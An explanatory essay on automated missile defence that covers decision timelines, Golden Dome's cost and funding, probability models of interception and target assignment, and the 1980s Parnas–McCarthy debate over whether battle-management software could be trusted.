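# Automated missile defence and the limits of mathematics in high-stakes defence decisions

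## What does an automated missile defence decide, and in how much time?

A missile defence is a set of sensors, computers and interceptors that detects, tracks and destroys attacking missiles or their warheads. An interceptor is a missile, or a smaller vehicle released by a missile, that destroys the target. In most current US systems, it does this by hitting the target at high speed. Battle management software combines the sensor data, assigns interceptors to targets, and orders or recommends firing. States have built such defences since the Cold War against threats ranging from short-range rockets to intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads between continents in about half an hour.

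An attack leaves so little time that designers hand much of the work to computers. A computer "decides" only in the sense that its program selects an output under rules that people wrote months or years earlier. It is hard to know in advance whether those rules are right, because nobody can rehearse a large missile attack at full scale. Mathematical models, proofs, tests and human supervisors all offer some reassurance, but how much they can offer depends first on what the system has to decide and how fast.

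### One missile, from launch to impact

A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes, called the boost phase, and then coasts along a path that gravity determines. *Summer Study 1985* gives figures for each phase of the flight. The Eastport Study Group, a panel from industry, government and academia, wrote it for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence research programme that President Reagan announced in 1983. The figures are still largely valid because they depend more on rocketry and distance than on electronics. A May 2026 study by the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, put the boost phase at three to five minutes.

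| Phase | What happens | Length for an ICBM | What the defence must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | Engines burn; the missile is one large, hot, fragile target | Several minutes | Is this a launch? Where is it going? Fire already? |
| Midcourse | Warheads and decoys coast through space | 20 to 30 minutes | Which objects are warheads? Which interceptor takes which? Did the shot work? |
| Terminal | Warheads re-enter the atmosphere | As little as 40 seconds | Which warheads are left, and can anything still reach them? |

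The system must first establish that a missile has taken off. This is its easiest judgement, because burning engines give off enormous amounts of energy with a distinctive spectrum that infrared satellites can detect. Establishing the purpose of the launch takes longer, because a rocket carrying a satellite and a missile carrying warheads can look much alike in their first seconds.

While a missile's engines burn, they can still change its speed and direction, so the software can predict only a broad region where it might land. Once the engines stop, the missile's position and velocity determine most of its remaining path. The missile then releases a carrier, known as the bus, which sends about ten warheads, and possibly decoys, onto slightly different paths. The software must predict each path separately.

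Telling warheads from decoys and debris, called discrimination, is harder. In space, a light balloon and a heavy warhead coast along the same path. Air slows the balloon more, but they don't reach the air until the terminal phase. Waiting until then to be certain leaves almost no time to intercept the warhead, while firing in midcourse may waste interceptors on balloons. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Defense Primer* (2025) still listed discrimination among the technical challenges of missile defence, forty years after the Eastport panel met.

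The software must also match interceptors to targets, so that every warhead is targeted and no two interceptors pursue the same one by accident. The Eastport Study Group would have divided this work by level, much as an army does. Computers close to the sensors would merge overlapping observations, and those in the middle would tell warheads from decoys and coordinate the shots. Near the top, software with data on the whole battle would choose which warheads to attack first in midcourse, so that no area's terminal defences were overwhelmed. The command authority would keep the highest-level decisions.

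The defence must then decide whether to fire and, if it does, find out whether the shot worked. With interceptors that destroy their target by impact, there is a delay between firing and knowing the result. If the defence has minutes to spare, it can fire, check the result and fire again. In the boost phase it may not have time to check, so planners have to allow for a second interceptor from the start. The CBO's worked example has 20 interceptors within reach of 10 missiles.

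Suppose, for illustration, that an interceptor orbits 600 kilometres from a rising missile and averages 6 kilometres a second, so that its flight takes 100 seconds. That leaves 80 seconds for detection, tracking, assignment and any human approval if the missile burns for three minutes, or 200 seconds if it burns for five. Faster-burning rockets, which the Eastport panel listed as a possible Soviet countermeasure, would shorten this time further. Submarine-launched missiles instead leave less time later in the flight, because their midcourse phase may be extremely brief or absent.

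### Firing, warning and retaliation

All of these judgements serve the decision to fire an interceptor. People often confuse that decision with two related ones. The first is declaring that the country is under attack, which is a judgement about the whole situation: how many missiles there are, where they came from, and whether anyone meant to launch them. The second is launching nuclear weapons in reply.

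A mistaken interceptor launch may waste a missile or, at worst, bring down an aircraft or a satellite launcher, whereas a mistaken nuclear launch could start the war that these systems exist to prevent. The Eastport Study Group relied on this difference when it considered human intervention necessary for strategic forces but thought that a solely defensive force might not require as much. It added that using SDI's sensors for attack warning "does not imply an automatic response" and could even give people more time to decide.

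That argument is reasonable as long as the decisions are independent, but in practice they have a good deal in common. The panel itself expected early SDI sensors to serve both offensive and defensive operations. A faulty sensor can therefore send tracks of nonexistent missiles both to the crew who fire interceptors and to the officers who judge whether an attack is under way. The danger is greatest under launch on warning, the practice of firing nuclear missiles before any incoming warhead has landed, because leaders then have only the evidence of an attack to go on.

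A defence can also relieve the pressure on leaders, because a government that expects to stop a single missile has less reason to answer it at once. Daniel Karbler, a retired general who led the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, discussed such an attack in CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026), a panel discussion at a Washington research institute. He imagined an adversary firing one missile at the United States to test its resolve, and argued that leaders need a defence to give them time to react adequately.

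A missile defence could also give an enemy a reason to strike first. The Congressional Research Service (2025) defines crisis stability as a state of relations in which neither nuclear-armed side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. A defence that can stop a dozen missiles but not several hundred would fail against a full attack, but it might stop the few missiles an enemy had left after suffering a first strike. In a crisis, that enemy has a reason to launch early, while it still has its whole force. This is true even if the defence works poorly, as long as the enemy fears it might work. The Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025) reports that some members of Congress have argued, in debates that go back to the 1950s, that homeland defences could destabilise deterrence in this general way.

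Missile defence is nuclear-adjacent because it affects what the people with authority to launch nuclear weapons see and how long they have to think about it. This is true even of a system that carries no nuclear weapons and has no authority to launch any.

### Terms for human control and for mathematical assurance

A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve each action, as when software recommends a shot and an officer presses a button to fire it. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it, as when a ship's defences fire automatically on incoming missiles and the crew can halt them. A human is *out of the loop* when nobody can intervene in time. An orbiting interceptor that fired five seconds after detecting a launch would belong in this last category even if an officer had a stop button, because the terms describe what a person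 can do in the time available, not which controls the designers installed.

In the CSIS discussion, Karbler argued that policy must move the authority to fire down to the lowest level possible, because some threats appear without warning and crews must act immediately. He meant delegating to people, but the same reasoning leads towards delegating to software when the margin is 80 seconds.

The mathematical vocabulary needs similar care. A *formal model* is a description of a system or a battle in mathematics or logic, from which people can calculate or prove results. The Eastport Study Group used a simple one to ask how much of an orbiting defence could act during the boost phase. It gave each weapon platform a reach of 2,000 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers

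π × 2,000² ≈ 12.6 million square kilometres,

or about 2.5 percent of the Earth's 510 million. With the platforms evenly spaced, it follows that only one in 40 can reach missiles that all rise from the same place. For a launch area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres the panel put the share at about 10 percent, and its simulations gave 30 to 40 percent for the midcourse phase.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must do. For example, it might require that the program never assign an interceptor to an aircraft that transmits a valid friendly code. *Verification* checks that the program meets the specification. Here, that means checking that no combination of inputs makes it break this rule. *Validation* checks that the specification and the model fit the real task, including whether friendly aircraft transmit valid codes in wartime, with damaged equipment and tired crews.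 A program can pass verification and still direct an interceptor at a friendly aircraft whose transmitter has failed.

### From Safeguard to Golden Dome

Several systems recur in the history of the subject. Safeguard, a US system with nuclear-armed interceptors, briefly guarded missile silos in North Dakota in the mid-1970s. SDI planned weapons in orbit and never fielded them, but it started a long dispute among computer scientists over whether anyone could trust its software. Patriot batteries protect limited areas on land against aircraft and shorter-range missiles, and Aegis does related work from warships and a few land sites. Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the main US protection against ICBMs, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Israel's Iron Dome shoots down short-range rockets.

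Golden Dome is a US missile defence programme that President Trump ordered on 27 January 2025, at first under the name Iron Dome for America. He asked for a defence against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States had previously sought to defend itself only against rogue states and accidental launches, and relied on its nuclear weapons to deter Russia and China.

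The Pentagon's first target is closer to the old policy than to the order. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the programme, said on 17 September 2026 that its first stage would defend against a rogue-state attack or a "decapitation" strike, meaning a surprise attack on the country's leaders. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), this stage is due by 2028 and mostly connects existing equipment. A second stage, due by 2035, would add technologies such as directed-energy weapons. Defending against decapitation strikes ties the programme directly to nuclear command, because the leaders it would protect would also order any retaliation.

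Its parts are existing radars, satellites and interceptors, new command-and-control software to connect them, and space-based interceptors if they prove feasible. Guetlein's office manages development, and the Army Space and Missile Defense Command will lead operations in support of US Northern Command (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Estimates of Golden Dome's cost differ by a factor of more than six. Trump gave a figure of $175 billion in May 2025, and Guetlein has since raised it to $185 billion over ten years. The CBO estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that broadly matches the executive order, with about 60 percent going to interceptors in space. *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (NPR, 2026) reports that Guetlein told lawmakers outside groups simply multiply the cost of older systems. The CBO suggested that the Pentagon may instead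 plan something smaller, or expect other budgets to pay for part of it. The aims Guetlein announced in September fit a smaller system. Outsiders cannot determine which explanation is right because the Pentagon has refused the CBO's requests for briefings.

The time limits of the boost phase account for much of the larger figure. The CBO assumed 7,800 interceptors in low orbit to engage 10 missiles at once. If 20 of them must always be within reach, about one in 390 is useful at any moment, against one in 40 in the Eastport model. A shorter reach would explain most of the gap, so changing one assumption can greatly alter the result of a correct calculation. Atmospheric drag limits each satellite to about five years, which adds to the cost because the constellation would need roughly 30,000 of them over two decades. Even then, the system "would not be an impenetrable shield", in the CBO's words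 as quoted by TWZ, and Russia or China could overwhelm it with their existing forces.

Funding is uncertain as 2026 ends. In July 2025 Congress provided about $24 billion for Golden Dome and related work through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain spending by simple majority. The Pentagon requested another $17.5 billion for fiscal 2027 and sought 98 percent of it through reconciliation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army and the Golden Dome Program*. In September the Senate majority leader indicated that the reconciliation money was unlikely to come. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee instead proposed $9.4 billion through the regular budget, about $8.1 billion less than the total request, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The committee's draft has not become law, according to The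 Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026), and the government is running on stopgap funding that expires on 11 December. Democrats, many of them doubtful about the programme's cost, take control of Congress in January.

The space-based interceptors have reached their first tests. In August Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed the first of four gates in a prize competition worth $3.2 billion. Bloomberg has since reported that defence officials dropped several firms from parts of the contest because their results at that gate were insufficient. According to UA.News' *SpaceX exits Golden Dome software competition in the US*, which relayed the report, SpaceX and two others lost their places in the group developing software to manage the network of armed satellites, though SpaceX still competes on hardware and works on other Golden Dome software.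 The announcement and the report can both be true if a firm could pass overall but fall short in one part, and Bloomberg had noted earlier that the contractors did not all have to demonstrate the same things. Flight tests begin in 2027, when the remaining teams must show that they can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space.

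## What can mathematical models of a missile battle predict?

In its worked example for Golden Dome, the CBO allowed two interceptors for every attacking missile. A short piece of probability theory explains the choice. The single-shot kill probability, written p, is the chance that one interceptor destroys its target, so the interceptor fails with probability 1 − p. If the result of one shot has no bearing on the next, n shots all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

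1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.6, one interceptor stops a warhead 60 percent of the time, two stop it 84 percent of the time, and four about 97 percent. Against ten warheads, with four interceptors for each, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.974 to the tenth power, or about 77 percent. Six interceptors per warhead, 60 in all, would raise it to 96 percent.

By this arithmetic, several mediocre interceptors can together provide a good defence, and official requirements have relied on this. According to *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999), the office then in charge of US missile defence wanted 95 percent confidence of destroying 95 percent of an attack, with four interceptors fired at each target. For an attack of 20 warheads, Wilkening interprets this as about a two-in-three chance that none gets through. The defence must then stop each warhead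 with a probability of about 0.98. By the formula, four interceptors can achieve this with a p of only 0.62 each.

### When one cause defeats every shot

The formula holds only if shots fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance of something that defeats every interceptor in the battle, such as a design flaw they all share. To keep the comparison fair, p stays at 0.6 overall, which means that each interceptor succeeds two times in three when the shared cause is absent (0.9 × 0.667 = 0.6). Four interceptors now stop a single warhead with probability

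0.9 × (1 − 0.333^4) ≈ 0.89.

The effect of a failure on the outcome of a ten-warhead attack depends on whether its cause arises separately for each warhead, as when the software mistakes one for a decoy, or affects the whole battle at once.

| Four interceptors per warhead, p = 0.6 | A given warhead stopped | All ten stopped | All ten get through | Average number getting through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
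| Shots fail independently | 97% | 77% | Practically nil | 0.26 |
| 10% shared cause, separate for each warhead | 89% | 31% | Practically nil | 1.1 |
| 10% shared cause, striking the whole battle | 89% | 79% | 10% | 1.1 |

In the last row the chance of a perfect defence is slightly higher than under independence, because successes now cluster as well as failures. An analyst who looked only at that column would miss that every warhead gets through in one battle in ten. Doubling the interceptors to eight per warhead raises the chance of stopping a given warhead only from 88.9 percent to just under 90, which is the most that is possible given the shared cause of failure.

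Wilkening builds such common-mode failures into his model. He writes the chance of stopping a warhead as

K = P(track) × [1 − (1 − k)^n],

where P(track) is the chance that the system detects the warhead, tracks it, recognises it as a warhead and passes the data to the interceptors. The k is the kill probability of one shot once all that has worked. If P(track) is below 0.98, no number of interceptors can meet the requirement described above. Wilkening thought that good sensors might push it above 0.95, and perhaps above 0.99, against simple missiles. Even with interceptors that never missed, the chance of stopping all 20 warheads would be 36 percent at 0.95 and 82 percent at 0.99. He left open how far countermeasures would lower it.

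No formula can settle that question, because the chance of a common failure is an input. Probability theory can be used to calculate what follows from a 10 percent chance, but not to establish that the chance is 10 percent rather than 1 or 40. Someone has to estimate it by listing possible causes, and the list will omit any that nobody has thought of. Firing interceptors one at a time does not reveal it either, since 60 successes in 100 separate trials would fit every row of the table. Firing several together would be more informative, but the United States has tried that only once with its main homeland defence, using two interceptors, according to *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of the American Physical Society, the US physicists' professional association.

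An enemy can also deliberately create a shared cause of failure. The physicists calculate that a one-megaton nuclear explosion 400 kilometres up would produce a cloud of ionised gas more than 400 kilometres across, and that radars would have difficulty tracking anything behind it. A warhead might also explode when an interceptor hits it, in which case the first successful interception would reduce the chances of every later shot.

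Even p, the probability that one interceptor stops a warhead, can be far from its estimate. Designers in the late 1990s expected values of 0.80 to 0.85, but Wilkening puts Patriot's figure in the 1991 Gulf War at between 0.09 and 0.25, and possibly lower. If p is 0.80, four independent shots stop a warhead 99.8 percent of the time. That falls to 68 percent if p is 0.25 and 31 percent if p is 0.09.

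The same caution applies to layered defences, which attack missiles in several phases of flight. If three layers each let through 20 percent of warheads and failed independently, together they would let through 0.8 percent. But their failures may not be independent. The American Physical Society points out that a boost-phase hit can destroy the rocket but leave the warhead intact, tumbling among debris. The warhead would then be harder for the midcourse layer to find than if the first layer had missed.

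### Choosing what to defend

A defence with too few interceptors can do better by giving up some targets to save others, a tactic called preferential defence. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study by a research office of the US Congress, illustrates this with an example in which 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets. Half the targets face one warhead each and half face three each. The defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss.

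If the software assigns the interceptors at random, it stops half of the warheads. About 250 of the lightly attacked targets survive. A heavily attacked target survives only if the defence stops all three of its warheads, which happens one time in eight, so about 62 of those survive, for a total of about 312. If the software protects the 500 lightly attacked targets first, it has 500 interceptors left, enough to save another 166 targets at three interceptors each. That makes 666, more than twice as many, because the defence doesn't use interceptors on targets that other warheads will destroy anyway.

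According to the office's analysts, the tactic requires sensors to predict where each warhead will land, to within several kilometres, while there is still time to intercept it. Warheads that manoeuvre would defeat this prediction. The tactic suits missile silos and command posts, where saving some fraction of a large set is useful. It would do little for a city, because protecting a third or half of the points an enemy might aim at would probably not save it.

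The defence must also tell warheads from decoys. If each warhead in the example travels with one perfect decoy, a lightly attacked target seems to face two warheads, so protecting it takes two interceptors. The defence then saves 500 targets instead of 666. With three decoys per warhead it saves 250, and with nine it saves 100.

The attacker can reduce the benefit without decoys by aiming two warheads at every target, which also leaves 500 survivors. As a partial answer, SDI planners wanted orbiting interceptors to thin out the attack at random in the boost phase, so that an evenly aimed attack would become uneven by the time the defence had to choose which warheads to intercept from the ground.

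### Matching interceptors to warheads

The interceptors in that example are identical, whereas a real interceptor has a different chance against each warhead, depending on distance, speed and angle of approach. Some warheads also threaten more valuable things than others. Mathematicians call the resulting puzzle the *weapon-target assignment problem*. Let V_i be the value of whatever warhead i threatens, and p_ij the chance that interceptor j destroys it. The aim is to assign each interceptor to one warhead so as to minimise the expected loss,

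Σ_i V_i × Π_j (1 − p_ij),

where the product runs over the interceptors assigned to warhead i.

The obvious rule of making the best available shot first, then the next best, can perform badly even with only two interceptors. Suppose the first has a 90 percent chance of destroying warhead A and an 80 percent chance of destroying warhead B, while the second can reach only A, with an 80 percent chance of destroying it. Under this rule, the first interceptor is sent to A, the second can only be sent to A as well, and B gets through. The defence destroys 0.98 warheads on average. Sending the first to B and the second to A raises the average to 1.6.

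A computer could avoid the mistake by checking every assignment, but there are too many. With 20 interceptors and 10 warheads there are 10^20 possibilities, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. Better methods skip most of them, but the general problem is *NP-hard*, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case exactly without the computing time growing very rapidly as the battle gets larger. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

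Computational hardness is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because it concerns worst cases and exact answers, and a battle manager can use a good answer that arrives in time. Some versions of the problem are also easy. If all the interceptors are interchangeable, sending each one where it adds most to the expected result gives the best assignment. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the orbiting interceptors planned for SDI's first phase would be spread so thinly that each carrier satellite could mostly fire at whatever was in its own range, without much risk that a neighbour had already fired at the same missile.

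The probabilities that go into the calculation are a bigger problem. If the interceptors in the preferential-defence example have a p of 0.6 instead of 1, the plan that saved 666 targets saves only about 336. Sending two interceptors at each warhead that threatens a lightly attacked target, and leaving the other targets undefended, would save 420. An assignment computed exactly from the wrong value of p can therefore be a poor one.

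### Missed warheads and false targets

Discrimination software can mistake a warhead for a decoy, so the defence doesn't fire at it, or mistake a decoy for a warhead, so the defence wastes interceptors on it. In Wilkening's model, sensors measure a property of each object, such as its infrared brightness, and the software treats everything above a threshold as a warhead. With a lower threshold, the software identifies more warheads but also mistakes more decoys for warheads.

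Consider 10 warheads among 90 decoys, with p = 0.6 and independent shots. The recognition rates below are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Warheads recognised | Decoys mistaken for warheads | Objects to shoot at | A given warhead stopped, 72 interceptors | A given warhead stopped, 144 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 10% | 18 | 88% | 90% |
| Lenient | 99% | 29% | 36 | 83% | 96% |

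With 72 interceptors, the strict setting is better because the lenient one leaves only two shots for each object. With 144, the lenient setting is better because extra shots don't help against warheads that the strict setting has failed to identify. The right threshold therefore depends on the number of interceptors left, which falls as the battle goes on.

It also depends on what the enemy's warheads and decoys look like, which the defence learns mainly by watching missile tests. Wilkening expected countries new to long-range missiles to test less often than the United States and Russia had. He argued that a defence with little information may have to set the threshold low and accept many false targets. The enemy can make warheads and decoys even harder to tell apart by disguising the warheads too, for example by hiding each one inside a balloon among empty balloons.

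The existing US system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has 44 interceptors. According to the American Physical Society, its operators would fire four or five at each object that they could not rule out as a warhead, so the system could cover between eight and eleven objects. Ten missiles that each released one convincing decoy would present 20 objects.

Checking each result before firing again, known as shoot-look-shoot, would make the supply of interceptors last longer. With p = 0.6 and a limit of four shots, the defence would use 1.6 interceptors per warhead on average instead of four, and stop just as many warheads. But the defence has to confirm each kill quickly and correctly, and the physicists doubt that current sensors can do this. They add that the method gives little advantage when the defence can't tell warheads from many decoys.

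### How many interceptors in orbit?

Boost-phase defence largely avoids the decoy problem, because the missile has not yet released its warheads. The difficulty is reaching the missile in time, and modelling can give a fairly definite estimate of what that requires. The American Physical Society study estimates how many interceptors the United States would need in low orbit against North Korean ICBMs. It considers the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15, which burns for 289 seconds, and the solid-fuel Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170 seconds.

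| Attack | No time to decide | 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s at once | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s at once | 16,000 | 36,000 |

In the middle column, the system fires almost automatically, as soon as it has a rough trajectory for the missile. Against the Hwasong-15, it fires 65 seconds after the missile's launch, and the interceptor must arrive by 285 seconds. Against the Hwasong-18, it fires at 45 seconds, and the interceptor must arrive by 165 seconds. Each interceptor accelerates at an average of 10 g to a speed of 4 kilometres a second.

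A rough calculation reproduces the fourfold gap between the two missiles. The interceptor has 220 seconds to reach the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 and 120 to reach the solid-fuel Hwasong-18. It loses the equivalent of 20 seconds of full-speed flight during the roughly 40 seconds it takes to accelerate, which leaves 200 seconds in one case and 100 in the other. Halving the flying time halves the interceptor's reach and quarters the area it can cover, so the defence needs four times as many interceptors to keep one within range. For the same reason, 30 seconds of deliberation more than doubles the constellation needed against the solid-fuel missile but adds less than 40 percent against the liquid-fuel one.

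Most of the study group's other assumptions favour the defence. The group assumes that every interceptor works, that one is enough for each missile, that the enemy uses no countermeasures, and that the system does not try to protect Alaska or the northern parts of the Midwest and the two coasts. The estimates are therefore closer to minimum requirements than to forecasts. However, the assumption about orbits may make them too high. Better-chosen orbits might cut the numbers by as much as half, though the physicists doubt that a real system could achieve such a large reduction. The CBO's figure of 7,800 for ten missiles falls within the study's range.

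The physicists concluded that no US system has been shown to work against a realistic ICBM threat, and that this is unlikely to change much within 15 years. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed when the first edition appeared. The agency has some support from the Pentagon's testing office, which has said that the midcourse system can stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures if all its planned sensors are available. The two sides disagree largely over which countermeasures North Korea would use.

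### An opponent who has studied the model

Missile defence planners, unlike engineers estimating how often a bridge will fail, face an enemy who can study the defence, work out which of its assumptions matter most and change the attack accordingly. A kill probability measured against last year's missiles may therefore not apply to the next attack.

For example, the number of space-based interceptors a defence needs depends on the timing of launches. Because satellites keep moving, fresh interceptors replace those over the launch area roughly every 200 seconds. According to the American Physical Society, a defence could therefore treat missiles launched further apart than that as single attacks. If North Korea launched ten Hwasong-15s this way, 400 interceptors might be enough, but the defence would need 4,000 if North Korea launched the same ten together.

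An extra missile is also cheaper to build than to defend against. The study group puts the price of an ICBM at about $20 million and estimates that the defence would have to spend around 1,000 times as much to match it. That ratio uses launch and hardware costs from 2012, and the group accepts that commercial prices could cut the cost of an orbital defence by a factor of ten or more. A tenfold cut would still leave the defence spending around 100 times as much as the attacker.

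Wilkening was more hopeful about the long run. He conceded that "the offense frequently has the last move", but noted that the United States has far more money and technical skill than most of its regional opponents. If it kept testing its defences against countermeasures its own specialists invented, he thought it might stay ahead of a country like North Korea. He thought it was unlikely to stay ahead of Russia, China or any country that received substantial help from them.

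Leaving the opponent's choices out of a model can change what people conclude from it. In March 2004 the Missile Defense Agency simulated an attack, and some reporters concluded that the system was limited by its number of interceptors. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *Response to MDA Simulation* (2019) that a real attacker would use simple countermeasures, which would severely reduce the kill probability. If so, adding interceptors, the natural remedy for a shortage, might achieve very little.

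Official models since then have not clearly done better. The American Physical Society, drawing on government audits, reports that simulations of the midcourse system routinely used optimistic figures for its performance, and that the Missile Defense Agency wrote its own descriptions of the threat without having defence intelligence validate them. In 2021 the Pentagon's testing office judged the simulations insufficient to quantify the system's effectiveness.

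Better management could correct only some of this. The Office of Technology Assessment could not see how anyone would collect real data to check a simulation of mass launches, nuclear explosions in space and an enemy's choice of countermeasures. But it also observed that the Soviet Union could not be sure an American defence would fail, and might therefore be more reluctant to attack. It added that the United States would not want to base a major change in nuclear strategy on a system in which it had little confidence.

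### What a doubtful model is good for

People who build these models often claim less for them than their critics suppose. *A Simple Ballistic-Missile-Defense Model to Help Decision Makers* presents its model as a way to show the whole picture and find the trade-offs that will dominate the design. Since nobody could say how well future defences would perform, Wilkening asked how well they would have to perform to be worth having, and offered his model as a framework for comparing people's expectations. For example, two analysts who disagree about whether a defence will work can use it to find that one puts P(track) at 0.99 and the other at 0.7.

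A model can also rank options correctly when its absolute numbers are badly wrong. If each warhead in the preferential-defence example has one perfect decoy, the tactic saves 500 targets, down from 666 without decoys. Random assignment also does worse, saving only about 133. Preferential defence is still clearly better, so a planner who overlooked the decoys would have overestimated how many targets he could save but still chosen the right tactic.

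This does not hold for every comparison. The ranking of the two discrimination thresholds reversed when the stock of interceptors doubled, and a shared cause of failure can make a cheaper sensor a better purchase than another hundred interceptors. Analysts can trust a ranking if it stays the same across the whole range of values that informed people consider possible, and they can check this by running the model many times. The fourfold gap between solid-fuel and liquid-fuel missiles passes this test fairly well because it depends on burn times and interceptor speed, and hardly at all on how much the interceptors cost or how often they work.

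## Can battle software be trusted before it has been used in battle?

A model of a missile battle treats the risk of software error as a probability, for example as part of the 10 percent chance that a single cause defeats every interceptor. Computer scientists have argued since the late 1960s about whether anyone can know that probability before the first battle.

The dispute began over the anti-ballistic missile plans that led to Safeguard. Kanakia's *Who Speaks for Science?* reports a talk in which the historian Rebecca Slayton described how computer professionals joined other scientists in calling those plans technically infeasible. Supporters of the plans could easily dismiss the computer professionals as pessimists, because computing did not yet have the standing it would gain by the 1980s.

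Safeguard's developers got their software to work, at least in tests. In the Bell System Technical Journal's *Safeguard Supplement* (1975), the editors said they believed it was the most complex real-time system anyone had successfully undertaken. According to *Data Processing System*, engineers tested the computers in New Jersey from 1970 and added a second set of computers the next year at a site for controlling the software. Field tests on a Pacific island also significantly affected the development programme, according to *SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System*.

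According to the Office of Technology Assessment, trials of the Safeguard prototype revealed that the designers had prepared the software for the wrong set of equipment faults. Because they had built fault handling into the design from the start, they could correct the mistake in a few weeks, although the correction involved perhaps 10 percent of the operational code. In a war they would have had only minutes to correct it. Safeguard was never used in battle, so nobody knows how many other wrong assumptions its software still contained.

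### Why software surprises the people who write it

The objection reached the front page of the *New York Times* in 1985, when David Parnas, a software engineer with more than eight years' work on military aircraft programs, resigned from the panel advising SDI on battle management computing. He gave his reasons in eight short essays in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He stressed that his argument was about software and that he had never objected to defence work as such.

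He began with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If a bridge holds 10 tonnes and also holds 12, an engineer can be confident that it will hold 11, because a small change in the load causes a small change in the strain. Mathematicians call this continuous behaviour. A program is not continuous, because it follows one set of instructions if a condition is true and another if it is false. A tiny change in the input can make it follow instructions it has never run before.

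Battle software has too many possible paths to check them all. A program that depends on 100 yes-or-no conditions can face 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. At a billion tests a second, trying every combination would take about 40 trillion years. Computer chips also have enormous numbers of states, but they consist largely of copies of small circuits, each of which engineers can test completely. Software has little of this repetition. Programmers can divide it into modules and analyse each one thoroughly, but Parnas argued that interactions between modules still produce surprises.

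In 2007, six F-22 fighters were flying from Hawaii to Japan when their computers crashed as they crossed the International Date Line, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*. The pilots lost navigation, fuel information and much of their communications. The aircraft and the air around them were much the same on both sides of the line. Because the weather was clear, the pilots could follow their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii. Programmers fixed the error within 48 hours.

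Parnas then argued that programmers must make assumptions about a target to write software that tracks and hits it. They use those assumptions to decide how the program recognises a warhead, how often it takes a measurement and how it filters out noise. The problem peculiar to SDI was that the Soviet Union would choose the warheads and decoys, and could change some of their characteristics on the day of the battle. He expected "subtle but fatal errors" to result.

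The software would also have to keep working while the enemy destroyed parts of the system. Parnas had seen programs cope well with broken equipment only when engineers could predict the likely failures from past experience, the failures were rare and independent of one another, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a space battle.

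Battle software must also finish its calculations in time. To guarantee this, programmers usually work out the heaviest possible load beforehand and build a schedule for it into the program. If they plan for 10,000 objects and the enemy sends 50,000, the program must leave some work undone, in conditions that nobody has observed. Parnas thought that designers could not predict SDI's worst case, because it depended on the attacker.

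Engineers in other fields deal with such uncertainties by testing the system. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software requires extensive ground tests, followed by flights that come close to battle conditions, and errors still appear in combat. Nobody could stage a nuclear attack to test SDI, or repair its software once a real attack began. Parnas recalled that the military had flown programmers to Navy ships by helicopter to fix software, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. He believed that software becomes reliable only through such modifications. He said that companies release a program when they are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy managers, and that users learn to avoid the errors that remain.

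Parnas did not expect better methods to remove the problem. In 1977 two Navy laboratories had asked him to rebuild a real-time Navy program using the best techniques that academics recommended. The project should have taken two to four years, but it was still under way eight years later. It showed that the techniques reduced errors without eliminating them, and that they worked best for people who had built a similar system before, which nobody had done for SDI. He also expected little help from mathematical proofs of correctness or from the artificial intelligence of the time.

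Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded." On this view, a team might write a program that would in fact stop the attack, but its members would have no good reason to think so beforehand. In his foreword, Parnas went further, saying that many computer scientists believed that such systems "cannot be built". The essays support the claim about confidence much better, because each step of his argument gives a reason why people could not know whether the software worked, and none shows that working software is impossible.

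### Is there a limit to the size of a correct program?

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", disputed the broader claim. In *Computing for SDI*, a set of draft statements from July 1985, McCarthy (1985) wrote that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs, though he accepted that the work might be difficult and slow. He added that nobody knew what SDI's software would have to do, because its sensors and weapons had not been chosen, so the critics' figure of 10 million instructions was as good or bad as any other.

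McCarthy also proposed that programmers build simulated battles more demanding than any real one was likely to be, and that they prove parts of the program correct and have a computer check the proofs. He said that many existing programs contained sections for emergencies too dangerous or expensive to stage, and that engineers had ways of making those sections reliable. If SDI needed better methods, he thought there was time to develop them alongside the hardware. He added that the attacker would depend on untested software too, since the devices that help warheads get past a defence also contain programs that are hard to debug.

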